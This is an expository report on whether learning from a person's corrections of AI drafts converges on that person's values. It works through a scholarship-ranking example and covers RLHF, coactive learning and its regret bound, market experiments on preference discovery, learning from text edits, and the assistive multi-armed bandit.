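# Specifying What You Want by Correcting Drafts: Does the Process Converge on Human Values?

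## How specifying by drafts works

People often get what they want from an AI system by correcting what it produces. Someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, asks for less flattery, and stops when the letter will do. Each correction carries some information about what the person wants, and a system can use these corrections to build an account of those wants and apply it to future letters. This is one approach to value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value instead of being given a fixed objective. Whether this process eventually produces an accurate account of what the person wants is an open question, and computer scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have all addressed it.

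In this report, the principal is the person or body whose wishes the system should serve. A draft is any output that the system offers for judgement, such as a text, plan, ranking or decision. A critique is the principal's response to a draft. The specification is the current account, in words, rules or numerical weights, of what the principal wants. The system uses it to produce new outputs.

### Why instructions leave things out

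The alternative to correcting drafts is to write everything down in advance. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, use the example "Write me a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. A person could supply those with some patience. It is harder to supply considerations that the person holds but doesn't think of until they see an output. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a tool for scoring cases with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), one participant already had a criterion for blood loss. After reading some cases, they added one for age, because the same loss is more serious in a child than in an adult. Written criteria can also turn out to be faulty when applied to examples. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own marking schemes by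 watching the system apply them to samples of writing.

Asking people what they want doesn't always help, because they may not know until they have drafts to react to. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, gets one in a neutral, formal tone, and feels that it isn't right but can't say why. The assistant asks what tone the user would like, and the user has no idea. A very emotional version is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that the essay should reveal something personal while keeping its emotions in check.

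Models sometimes meet requirements that the instructions leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, one of which was giving travel advice. They left requirements out of the instructions and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement with at least 98% accuracy. For requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather, that share was 22.9%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably do better. But Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on unstated requirements that nearly everybody shares, so a principal with unusual wishes may not be able to rely on this. A very long list of instructions doesn't solve the problem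 either, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

### One round of the cycle

Suppose the chair of a scholarship committee wants a system to rank applicants by financial need and grades. Each applicant has a mark from 0 to 10 on both. The specification is a single formula,

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{need} + (1-w)\cdot \text{grades},$$

where $w$ is the weight on need. The chair hasn't said how the two should trade off, so the system starts from $w = 0.5$.

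From this specification the system produces a draft, a ranked list. Ben (need 5, grades 9) scores 7.0 and stands above Amara (need 8, grades 5), who scores 6.5. The chair looks at the list and moves Amara above Ben. That is her critique. Now comes the update. Amara outscores Ben only if

$$8w + 5(1-w) > 5w + 9(1-w),$$

which works out to $w > 4/7$, or about 0.57. The system therefore raises the weight on need to 0.6 and draws up a new list, with Amara at 6.8 and Ben at 6.6. The chair reads the new list and the cycle starts again.

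When the specification is written in words, each update is an edit to the text, and somebody has to decide how much to edit. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), on turning experts' marginal comments into written criteria, gives explicit instructions for this step. They are to sharpen the boundaries of existing criteria before adding a new one, to add one when a concern keeps coming back that no revision of the existing criteria can cover, and never to drop a criterion merely to keep the list short. The chair's system would have to make the same decision if she wrote "Amara has been working nights" next to the name. It could treat the comment as a qualification to the grades criterion or as a third criterion.

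The cycle is meant to achieve what Terry and colleagues call "specification alignment", the process by which a person and a system come to agree on what the system should do. The person provides a goal or the system infers one, the person confirms that the system has interpreted it correctly, and the two make refinements "until sufficient alignment has been reached". Terry and colleagues distinguish this from process alignment, which concerns how the system does the work, and evaluation alignment, which concerns the person's ability to verify and understand the result.

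They also separate how well a system understands the goal from how well it carries it out, which matters when learning from corrections. Ben may rank above Amara because the weight on need is too low or because the system misread Amara's transcript. If the chair moves Amara up because of the misreading and the system adjusts the weight, it has treated the correction of a clerical error as evidence about how much need should count.

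Working by drafts means the system acts first and the principal checks afterwards. Terry and colleagues accept this order where editing a result takes no more effort than editing the instructions, and reject it where an action is costly, dangerous or irreversible. A list on the chair's screen is harmless, but letters of award are hard to take back once sent.

### What the system can infer from a critique

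The chair could have responded in ways other than moving a name. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating every such response as a choice from a set of options, some visible and some only implied. The system infers that the chosen option is at least roughly the best of the set by the person's own standards, so what it can learn depends on what the other options were.

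When someone chooses between two drafts, the options are explicit. Jeon and colleagues show that if the specification consists of weights, one comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. For the chair, it rules out everything below 4/7. But a comparison gives no information about anything on which the two drafts agree. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a robot picks a path around a rug, and comparing two paths that both reach the goal doesn't show the robot how much the goal matters.

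When the principal edits a draft, the cautious inference is only that she prefers the edited version to the original. A bolder inference is that the chair preferred this edit to every other she could have made, which would mean that she approves of the rest of the list. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on implied options is risky because the system may assume the wrong set of options. For example, the chair may have stopped reading at the tenth name and never considered changing the later ones.

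A bare complaint ("this isn't right") gives much less information than a specific correction. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, it indicates only that the draft fell short of what the person expected, not where. In the experiments in *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), vague feedback often brought no further improvement after a few turns or made the output worse, while feedback that named a particular aspect reliably changed that aspect.

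A stated reason can introduce a consideration that the formula leaves out, which no choice between rankings can do. If the chair writes that Amara's grades deserve more credit because she earned them while working thirty hours a week, no value of $w$ can express that reason. But the system then has to interpret the chair's sentence to work out which outcomes fit it, and the sentence leaves unclear whether caring for a sick parent counts like paid work.

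People are not perfectly consistent, so most systems treat a choice as evidence about the principal's scores, and not as proof. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks draft A over draft B when the person's scores for them are $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the chair's own weight on need, which the system can't see, is 0.7. Amara is then worth 7.1 to her and Ben 6.2. The difference is 0.9, and $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$ is about 0.71, so under the model she chooses Amara 71 times in 100. If her weight were 0.5, it would be 38 times in 100. Her choice of Amara therefore favours 0.7 over 0.5 by nearly two to one. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make all her recorded choices most probable. This choice alone would push the weight on need all the way to 1, so fitting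 requires many choices between different pairs, which favour different weights and together narrow the range. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a hundred points to every applicant's score would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading the fitted scores as absolute measures of worth.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a similar process on a large scale. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave it its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short film clips of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a score to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. Makers of language models do the same with text. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each request, as Shi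 describes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). The developers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers yield 36) and used the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an output. They then trained the language model to score well on it. The chair corrects her own list and can look at the resulting weight, whereas RLHF combines the annotators' judgements in one reward model, and most of the people who later use the system had no part in those judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out another difference: developers fit the score to comparisons but then use it to train behaviour, and this mismatch can lead to behaviour that is not the best by the person's real standards.

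### Three meanings of convergence

A process like the chair's can converge in three senses. The principal may stop objecting to the drafts, the specification may stop changing, or the specification may come to predict how the principal would judge new cases. The first is enough for a user who needs one cover letter, but a principal who wants the system to go on deciding next year, for other applicants, needs the third.

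Objections can stop long before that. After a single correction, the list ranks Amara above Ben, as the chair wants. She has no further objections, so the weight is still 0.6 when Chloe and Dan apply the next year.

| Applicant | Need | Grades | Score by the specification ($w=0.6$) | Score by the chair's own weight ($w=0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
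| Chloe | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Dan | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The system ranks Dan above Chloe, but the chair would rank Chloe above Dan. The first year's exchange could not have exposed this error, because every weight above 4/7 puts Amara above Ben. The example even favors the process, because it assumes the chair cares only about need and grades.

Yang and colleagues describe the same thing happening to software developers, who write instructions, notice a bad output, add a line, and carry on until the outputs look right. Some requirements matter only under certain conditions, others fail rarely but badly, and others are hard to check by eye, so they stay missing while every inspected example looks fine. Temperament may also lead people to stop too early. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt* (2023), found that non-experts tended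 to generalise from single observations instead of varying their inputs in a controlled way.

Held-out cases can test whether a description of someone's preferences matches their judgments. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave people a few minutes to convey their preferences to GPT-4, either by writing a paragraph or by interacting with a system that gathered them. The person and the model then separately judged cases that had not been part of the exchange. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. This example involves one person and no drafts, but that person's judgment of a case contradicted a rule they had written and not revised. Across the email task, the written paragraphs made the model's predictions slightly worse than giving it no information,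 though Li and colleagues allow that this may be noise.

A held-out test assumes that the chair has a judgement of Chloe and Dan for the system to predict, and that the drafts have not changed it. Views differ on whether such assumptions hold. Coactive learning, a mathematical model in which users return slightly improved versions of what the system offers, assumes that the principal had a definite preference all along and that each correction reveals a little more of it. Others think that people learn what they want by trying things, so a draft informs the principal as much as the system. Researchers who speak of preference construction hold that judging itself helps to form the preference. They can point to criteria drift, the change in people's standards that Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) as participants graded outputs. A view from philosophy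 is that what a person wants becomes settled through reflection, as they revise their general principles and their judgements of cases in light of each other until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. Sceptics argue that a principal can approve only what looks right, so repeated approval favours drafts that look right, whether or not they are.

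## The view that drafts reveal existing preferences

Suppose the scholarship chair has ranked applicants for twenty years without ever putting a number on how much need should count. She can only guess at the weight if asked, but when she sees a list with Ben above Amara, she moves Amara up at once. A natural explanation is that she already has a preference but can't write it down. On this view, she has what economists call a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. She applies this rule to each draft, and her corrections gradually convey it to the system.

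She only has to find something better than the draft in front of her. She needn't know what the best list looks like, or how much better one list is than another. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) give the example of a service that recommends film A to someone who then browses the catalogue and rents film B. The service learns that B suits this person better than A, even though the catalogue may hold better films that the person never came across.

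If the preference exists before the drafts do, it shouldn't matter much which drafts the chair sees. Two chairs with the same values who start from different lists should still finish with the same ranking, apart from mistakes that further rounds would remove. Economists have tested a similar prediction using markets instead of drafts.

### Evidence from repeated markets

Charles Plott named the economic version of this view the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In his account, people may be wrong about their own preferences at first, but they "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano's *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, 2008). Practice removes the errors in their early choices, so their later choices show the preferences they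 already had. If this is right, well-known inconsistencies in people's choices should fade as they make the same kind of trade repeatedly.

One of these inconsistencies is that people ask far more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Another is preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

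*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) explains how a market could correct such errors. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she buys at a loss and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't buy, so she loses nothing and has no reason to change her bid. A market therefore corrects only the errors that lose someone money. Correcting drafts has the same limit, which is why the chair's system kept its weight of 0.6 on need.

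Several earlier experiments had found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks with repetition. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) had already suggested a rival explanation, which they called shaping: people may adjust their preferences in response to the prices they see. Many of the earlier experiments used auctions in which the winning buyer paid the second-highest bid and the winning seller received the second-lowest ask. Prices were therefore higher than most bids in the buying auctions and lower than most asks in the selling auctions. If everyone moved towards the last price, bids would rise, asks would fall, and the gap would close even if nobody had discovered an existing preference. Loomes and colleagues report results from Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) that fit this explanation. In ten-person auctions for coffee mugs,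 the gap narrowed when the second-ranked offer set the price and widened when the ninth-ranked offer did.

In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues set the price at the middle bid or ask, which removes that bias. They had 175 students trade two bets, a risky one (a 19% chance of £18) and a safer one (an 81% chance of £4). Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose directly between the bets.

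| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between ask and bid, risky bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between ask and bid, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose the safer bet but asked more for the risky one | 49 people | 42 people |
| Chose the risky bet but asked more for the safer one | 10 people | 19 people |
| Chose the safer bet but bid more for the risky one | 39 people | 41 people |
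| Chose the risky bet but bid more for the safer one | 10 people | 12 people |

The gap shrank, as Plott's hypothesis predicts. By the sixth round, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero among the traders whose offers set the price. Preference reversals, however, rose slightly, from 59 to 61 when people were selling and from 49 to 53 when they were buying. Loomes and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gap comes partly from people haggling when it doesn't benefit them, which leads to worse results in the market. Reversals may come from the way people work out a price, for instance by starting from the prize and not adjusting far enough for the odds, and the market gives them no feedback about this mistake.

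Tufano's experiment comes closer to the case of two chairs with different drafts. He had 200 students taste a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink, then asked how much they would want to be paid to drink 60 ml of it. Each student was randomly assigned to one of 32 small markets, so under Plott's hypothesis the average ask should be about the same in every market, early and late. The averages didn't differ significantly in the first period, but they did by the sixth, when the market a student had joined accounted for 57% of the variation in asks, up from 17%. The drink was the same in every market, and students couldn't learn from the price how much they disliked it. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, also found that uninformative prices shifted people's valuations, and that more market experience sometimes strengthened the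 effect.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people moved towards earlier prices, as shaping predicts, and strong signs that they bid less after a bad outcome. Their results don't support discovery either. A moderate amount of trading removed the usual preference reversals, but further trading produced the opposite kind, which is odd if experience uncovers a consistent preference.

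Markets correct some errors, and Plott's hypothesis explains those well, but it does badly on preference reversal and the vinegar drink. A defender can reply that students have no settled view of what drinking vinegar is worth, whereas the chair has twenty years of practice. Work by John List, which Loomes and colleagues cite, gives this reply some support. In the market for sports cards, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. But List also found that professional card dealers made a "more is less" error, so long practice doesn't guarantee consistency.

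### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims turn the same idea into an algorithm and prove a result about it. They assume that the principal has a utility function and can improve on a draft, and ask how good the system's drafts are guaranteed to become.

In each round $t$ the system sees a context $x_t$, such as this year's applicants, and offers a draft $y_t$. The principal returns an improved version $\bar y_t$. The best draft available in that context is $y_t^*$, which neither of them needs to know. The principal's utility is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum:

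$$U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the draft's features, which are numbers that describe it (for an applicant, need and grades), and $w_*$ lists the principal's true weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

The next condition describes how good the corrections are:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

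The left side is what the principal gains from her correction. The bracket is what she could have gained by choosing the best draft of all, which is also the system's regret for that round. The number $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1, is the share of this possible gain that her corrections achieve. If $\alpha = 1$ she always returns the best draft, and if $\alpha = 0.1$ she achieves at least a tenth of the possible gain. The slack $\xi_t$, which is zero or more, covers rounds in which she falls short of that share or makes things worse. Any correction satisfies the condition if the slack is large enough, so the condition measures the quality of the corrections. The system doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\xi_t$.

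The system keeps its own weights $w_t$ and always offers the draft that scores highest under them. After each correction it adds the features of the improved version and subtracts those of its own draft:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

This is a variant of the perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s. The ordinary perceptron needs someone to supply the right answer after each error, but for this variant a better answer is enough.

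### A worked example

Suppose the committee has one scholarship to give, and marks now run from 0 to 1. The chair's true weights are 2 for need and 1 for grades. The system starts with weights of 0 for need and 1 for grades, so only grades count.

| Applicant | Need | Grades | Chair's utility | Score at (0, 1) | Score at (0.3, 0.75) | Score at (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 0.400 | 0.570 | **0.740** |
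| B | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.55 | **0.950** | **0.803** | 0.655 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.90 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.710 |

The system proposes B. The chair replaces B with C, perhaps because she hasn't reached A's file yet. C is 0.3 higher than B on need and 0.25 lower on grades, so the weights become (0.3, 0.75). B still scores highest, so the system proposes it again. The chair again replaces it with C, and the weights become (0.6, 0.5). Now the system proposes A, the best of the three by the chair's own utility, although she never named A. She favoured need over grades in both corrections, and A has more need than C.

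Her corrections gained 0.35 (from 1.55 to 1.90) out of a possible 0.65, so they meet the condition with no slack for $\alpha$ just under 0.54.

The output has now converged, but the specification hasn't. The chair gives need twice the weight of grades, but the system gives it only 1.2 times the weight. With A on the screen, she has nothing to correct, so the system's weights stay wrong, as they did with Amara and Ben.

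The theorem that follows starts from weights of zero, where all three applicants tie. If the system picked B first, one correction would give the weights (0.3, −0.25), and A would then rank highest. That specification selects the chair's favourite even though it counts good grades against an applicant.

### Why the average regret falls

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by the average regret over $T$ rounds:

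$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

They prove that

$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the length of the vector of true weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $R$ is the greatest length that any draft's feature vector can have.

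The proof compares two facts about the system's weights. Write $d_t = \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$ for the change that one correction makes. The squared length of the weights after the correction is

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot d_t + \lVert d_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 4R^2$$

The middle term can't be positive. The system offered $y_t$ because it scored highest under $w_t$, so the correction can't score higher under those weights. The last term is at most $(2R)^2$ because neither feature vector is longer than $R$. The weight vector starts at zero, so its squared length after $T$ rounds is at most $4R^2T$, and its length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

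Now multiply the final weights by the true ones. Since the final weights are just the sum of all the corrections,

$$w_*\cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_*\cdot d_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

which is the total that the principal has gained by correcting. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so this total is at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. It grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and the gain per round has to shrink.

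The feedback condition connects those gains to regret. In every round the principal gains at least $\alpha$ times the regret, less the slack, so

$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;\le\; 2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$$

Moving the slack to the right-hand side and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound. Starting from other weights, such as (0, 1), changes the constants but not the rate.

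The proof doesn't require the contexts to resemble each other from round to round, so the result covers new applicants as they arrive, as long as the chair keeps correcting drafts. But the result concerns an average of outputs, so an occasional bad draft can still appear late in the process, and the system's weights need not approach hers.

The bound can also be very loose. In the scholarship example, $R$ is about 1 and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is about 2.24, so with no slack the bound is roughly $8.3/\sqrt{T}$. The worst possible regret in that example is 0.65, and the bound stays above this for about 160 rounds, even though the system found A after two corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. In the case they construct, every round depends on a feature that no earlier round involved, so past corrections don't help.

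### Whether real corrections are improvements

The theorem is useful only if people's corrections improve on the drafts. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions using Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, then used five people's judgements of relevance to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the clicks hadn't changed the order. The pattern held for students whose results the experimenters had deliberately reversed or partly swapped. This is decent evidence that corrections based on clicks improve the list, though improvement was measured by the assessors' judgements of relevance rather than the students' own utility.

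Their other tests used simulated users built from real ratings. With web-search data from Yahoo, regret approached zero when the simulated user followed a linear utility function exactly. When the corrections came from the actual relevance ratings, which no linear formula fits perfectly, regret levelled off above zero. Weakening the corrections by lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than the tenfold increase the bound allows.

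Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extend the approach to other kinds of critique, such as choosing between two actions or telling a robot to avoid doors. They simulated a small robot car driving through houses, with a computer program as its teacher. Every kind of feedback brought the loss close to zero when the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors. In two other tasks, the loss levelled off well above zero. Schmittle and colleagues attribute this to the teacher tolerating errors that were too large for those tasks before correcting the car. They also point out that nobody can calculate $\alpha$ in practice, because that would require knowing the best action by the teacher's real standards, which is what the system is trying to learn.

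### Adding a consideration the system lacks

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) lets the principal add a missing feature, such as caring for a sick parent, by giving a reason. In the paper's example, someone planning a trip to New York says they would rather visit the Museum of Modern Art than Central Park. When the system asks why, they say they prefer indoor activities in winter. The system adds a feature for "winter and indoors" with a weight of zero, then applies the usual update.

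Asking for a reason takes up the principal's time, so Teso and colleagues have the system ask only when no set of weights could account for all the corrections so far. Suppose the chair picks an applicant with slightly more need and slightly lower grades than the system's choice. Later she picks one with less need and higher grades than the system's choice, by exactly the same amounts. No weights on need and grades can explain both choices, so either something else mattered or she made a mistake, in which case the question wastes her time.

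The regret bound gains one term:

$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t + \eta_t)$$

The new quantity $\eta_t$ is the part of the principal's gain in round $t$ that comes from features the system doesn't yet have. The proof is nearly the same as before. The system's weights record only gains from its current features, so the total gain now equals $w_*\cdot w_{T+1}$ plus the sum of the missing parts. Each good critique removes one of those parts, and naming the most important missing feature first removes the largest.

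Teso and colleagues tested coactive critiquing on 20 simulated users. In an artificial task with 50 features, ordinary coactive learning that started with all 50 reached zero median regret in 11 rounds. Coactive critiquing started with two features and took 41 rounds, by which time it had acquired about 30. Ordinary coactive learning with a random 80% of the features never reached zero. In a second task, planning tourist routes among ten cities in the Italian province of Trentino, coactive critiquing performed about as well from the fiftieth round as a system that had started with 60% of the features. By then, coactive critiquing had about 20 features and the other system had about 75.

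These results show that a few well-chosen reasons can be more useful than a long list of features fixed in advance. But the simulated users had unchanging weights on every feature, and usually named an important one. Teso and colleagues motivate the method by observing that people become aware of new criteria while they look at options, but their simulation omits this. They also assume an interface that turns the principal's reason into a precise feature, which leaves aside the problem of interpreting that reason.

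### Learning from edits to text

Language models made it possible to keep the specification in words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from users' edits to a model's text, and CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it. CIPHER infers a description of the preference behind an edit and adds that description to later instructions to the model. It did better than the alternatives on two tasks in which GPT-4 played the user, but Gao and colleagues left tests with people for later.

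The preferences in those tasks were an imperfect test. *PREDICT* (2024) notes that some, such as "skillful foreshadowing", had little effect on the text, and that others, such as "clear", describe how a language model writes anyway. A system can satisfy a preference for clarity without learning anything about the user.

Newer work uses edits to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats an edit as a text to imitate, as a sign that the user prefers the edited version to the original, and as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. The aim is to keep total editing low over time. The paper argues that edits should be fairly good evidence because users have a stake in solving their own problems. This is plausible, but a lack of edits can also mean that the user gave up and accepted a mediocre draft.

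*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from requests such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". It compares the model's internal activity during the first reply and the revised one, averages the difference over many conversations with the same user, and adds that average to the model's activity when it answers something new. The method assumes that users' requests raise their satisfaction on average. This is close to a version of the coactive condition for which Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a bound. In a test with 40 simulated users, new topics and a language model as judge, the best setting raised the smaller of two models from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins in paired comparisons. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of that size means winning about four comparisons in five.

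It is less clear how much of this improvement reflects individual preferences. For five users, Wang and colleagues also tried steering the model with other users' averages. On the smaller model, each user's own average beat the others by only 32 to 72 points. The comparison covers few users, but it suggests much of the gain came from changes most of the simulated users would have welcomed.

In all of these studies of edits and revision requests, the researchers gave the simulated user a profile or a preference beforehand. The studies can therefore test whether a system recovers an existing preference, but not whether people have one.

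### What the guarantee assumes

The proof uses the same true weights $w_*$ in every round. Suppose the chair counts need twice as heavily as grades in spring and does the reverse by autumn. The bound still holds for either set of weights, but corrections that served the other set count as slack, just as mistakes do. If the chair doesn't yet know what she wants, there may be no $w_*$ to which the bound could apply.

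Her corrections must also improve the drafts by her own standards. If the slack averages 0.1 per round, the first term of the bound stays at $0.1/\alpha$ however long the process runs. With $\alpha = 0.54$, this allows a lasting regret of about 0.19, more than a quarter of the worst possible regret in the scholarship example. Approving a poor draft also adds slack. If she is tired and approves B, she gains nothing where the condition requires a gain of 0.35, so the slack for that round is 0.35.

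Finally, the features have to cover everything she cares about. If caring for a sick parent matters to her but isn't in the data, the system will make mistakes on some applicants until she names that feature.

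## The view that people learn what they want by trying things

Coactive learning assumes that the scholarship chair can recognise a better list when she sees one. But suppose her committee has always split its money into five small awards, and the system's draft proposes one full scholarship instead. She has never run such a scheme and won't know how satisfied she is with it until she has, so rejecting the draft would be a guess.

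On this view, there is a fact about what would satisfy the chair, and she learns it through experience. Her early critiques are guesses, and a system that treats them as reports of a settled preference will build them into the specification.

The coactive guarantee allows for some of these mistakes. They count as slack, and if they disappear as the chair gains experience, average slack falls to zero and so does average regret. The guarantee doesn't protect her from mistakes she never discovers, which can happen when a wrong guess stops her from trying the alternative.

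### The assistive multi-armed bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation mathematically. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem in the theory of learning. A player faces several options, each with an unknown average payoff, and tries to find the best one without losing too much on the others. Regret is again the shortfall from the best option, measured here by average payoff and added up over the rounds.

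In the assistive version, a principal and a system play together. A round has three steps:

1. The principal requests an option, based on the options she has received so far and how each one turned out.
2. The system sees the request and delivers either that option or a different one. It remembers all earlier requests and deliveries.
3. The principal experiences the delivered option and its payoff, which the system never sees.

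The system therefore has to work out which option is best only from her requests, which she makes while she is still finding that out herself.

A principal who already knows her mind is easy to help. Suppose she requests the best option more often than any other, and her occasional slips don't depend on what happened earlier. The system can simply deliver whatever she has requested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds they play:

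$$\text{total regret} \;\le\; \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average payoff of option $i$, $f_i$ is the share of her requests that go to it, and the star marks the best option. With two options whose average payoffs differ by 0.2, the limit is about 2.4 if she requests the better one 70% of the time. On her own, she would lose an average of 0.06 a round by choosing the worse option, so her total loss would reach 2.4 after 40 rounds.

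No such limit exists for a principal who is still learning. For some sets of payoffs, even a player who sees every payoff has total regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The system sees no payoffs, so it can't do better.

### How one bad trial can lock in an error

Suppose the five small awards always leave the chair half satisfied, a payoff of 0.5. The full scholarship has a payoff of 1 with probability 0.7, when the student does well, and 0 otherwise. Its average payoff is 0.7, so it is better by 0.2 a year. The chair is a greedy learner, meaning she asks for whichever scheme has the higher average so far, and she is willing to try the new one once.

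The first student drops out with probability 0.3. If that happens, the chair's average for the full scholarship is 0, against 0.5 for the small awards, so she goes back to small awards. She never asks for the full scholarship again, so its average stays at 0, and she loses 0.2 every year from then on.

Even if the new scheme succeeds in the first year, failures in the next two years bring its average down to a third, and she gives it up. If she stays with it on a tie, she abandons it as soon as failures outnumber successes, and the chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

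A system that delivers the principal's most frequent request, with ties going to the latest one, works well when she knows what she wants, but it makes the chair's error permanent if the first student drops out. By the second year she has asked for each scheme once, so the system delivers her latest request, the small awards, and she keeps requesting them. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that if a greedy learner and a system following this rule both choose an option with a known payoff in the same round, they choose it in every later round. For some payoffs this happens with positive probability, so the average regret doesn't fall to zero.

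Chan and colleagues fix the problem by having the system sometimes deliver an option the principal didn't request. It never stops trying every option, but these trials take up a shrinking share of rounds. In all other rounds, it delivers her most frequent request. For example, it could deliver the full scholarship in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever she requests. That makes 10 forced trials in the first 100 rounds and 100 in the first 10,000, so the share falls from 10% to 1%.

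The chair's average for the full scholarship now keeps moving towards 0.7. The chance that fewer than half the trials have succeeded is about 5% after ten trials and roughly one in 100,000 after a hundred. Once her average rises above 0.5, she starts asking for the full scholarship herself, and when those requests outnumber her requests for small awards, the system switches to the full scholarship. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero under this rule if the principal requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The principal can therefore make some mistakes and doesn't have to explore on her own.

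This guarantee applies only in the very long run. If the chair has asked for small awards 30 times, she must ask for the full scholarship more than 30 times before the system switches, which would take more than 30 years at one award a year. Each forced trial also commits money against her stated wish. Deliberate exploration is better suited to choices that come up often and where mistakes do little harm, such as the tone of an email.

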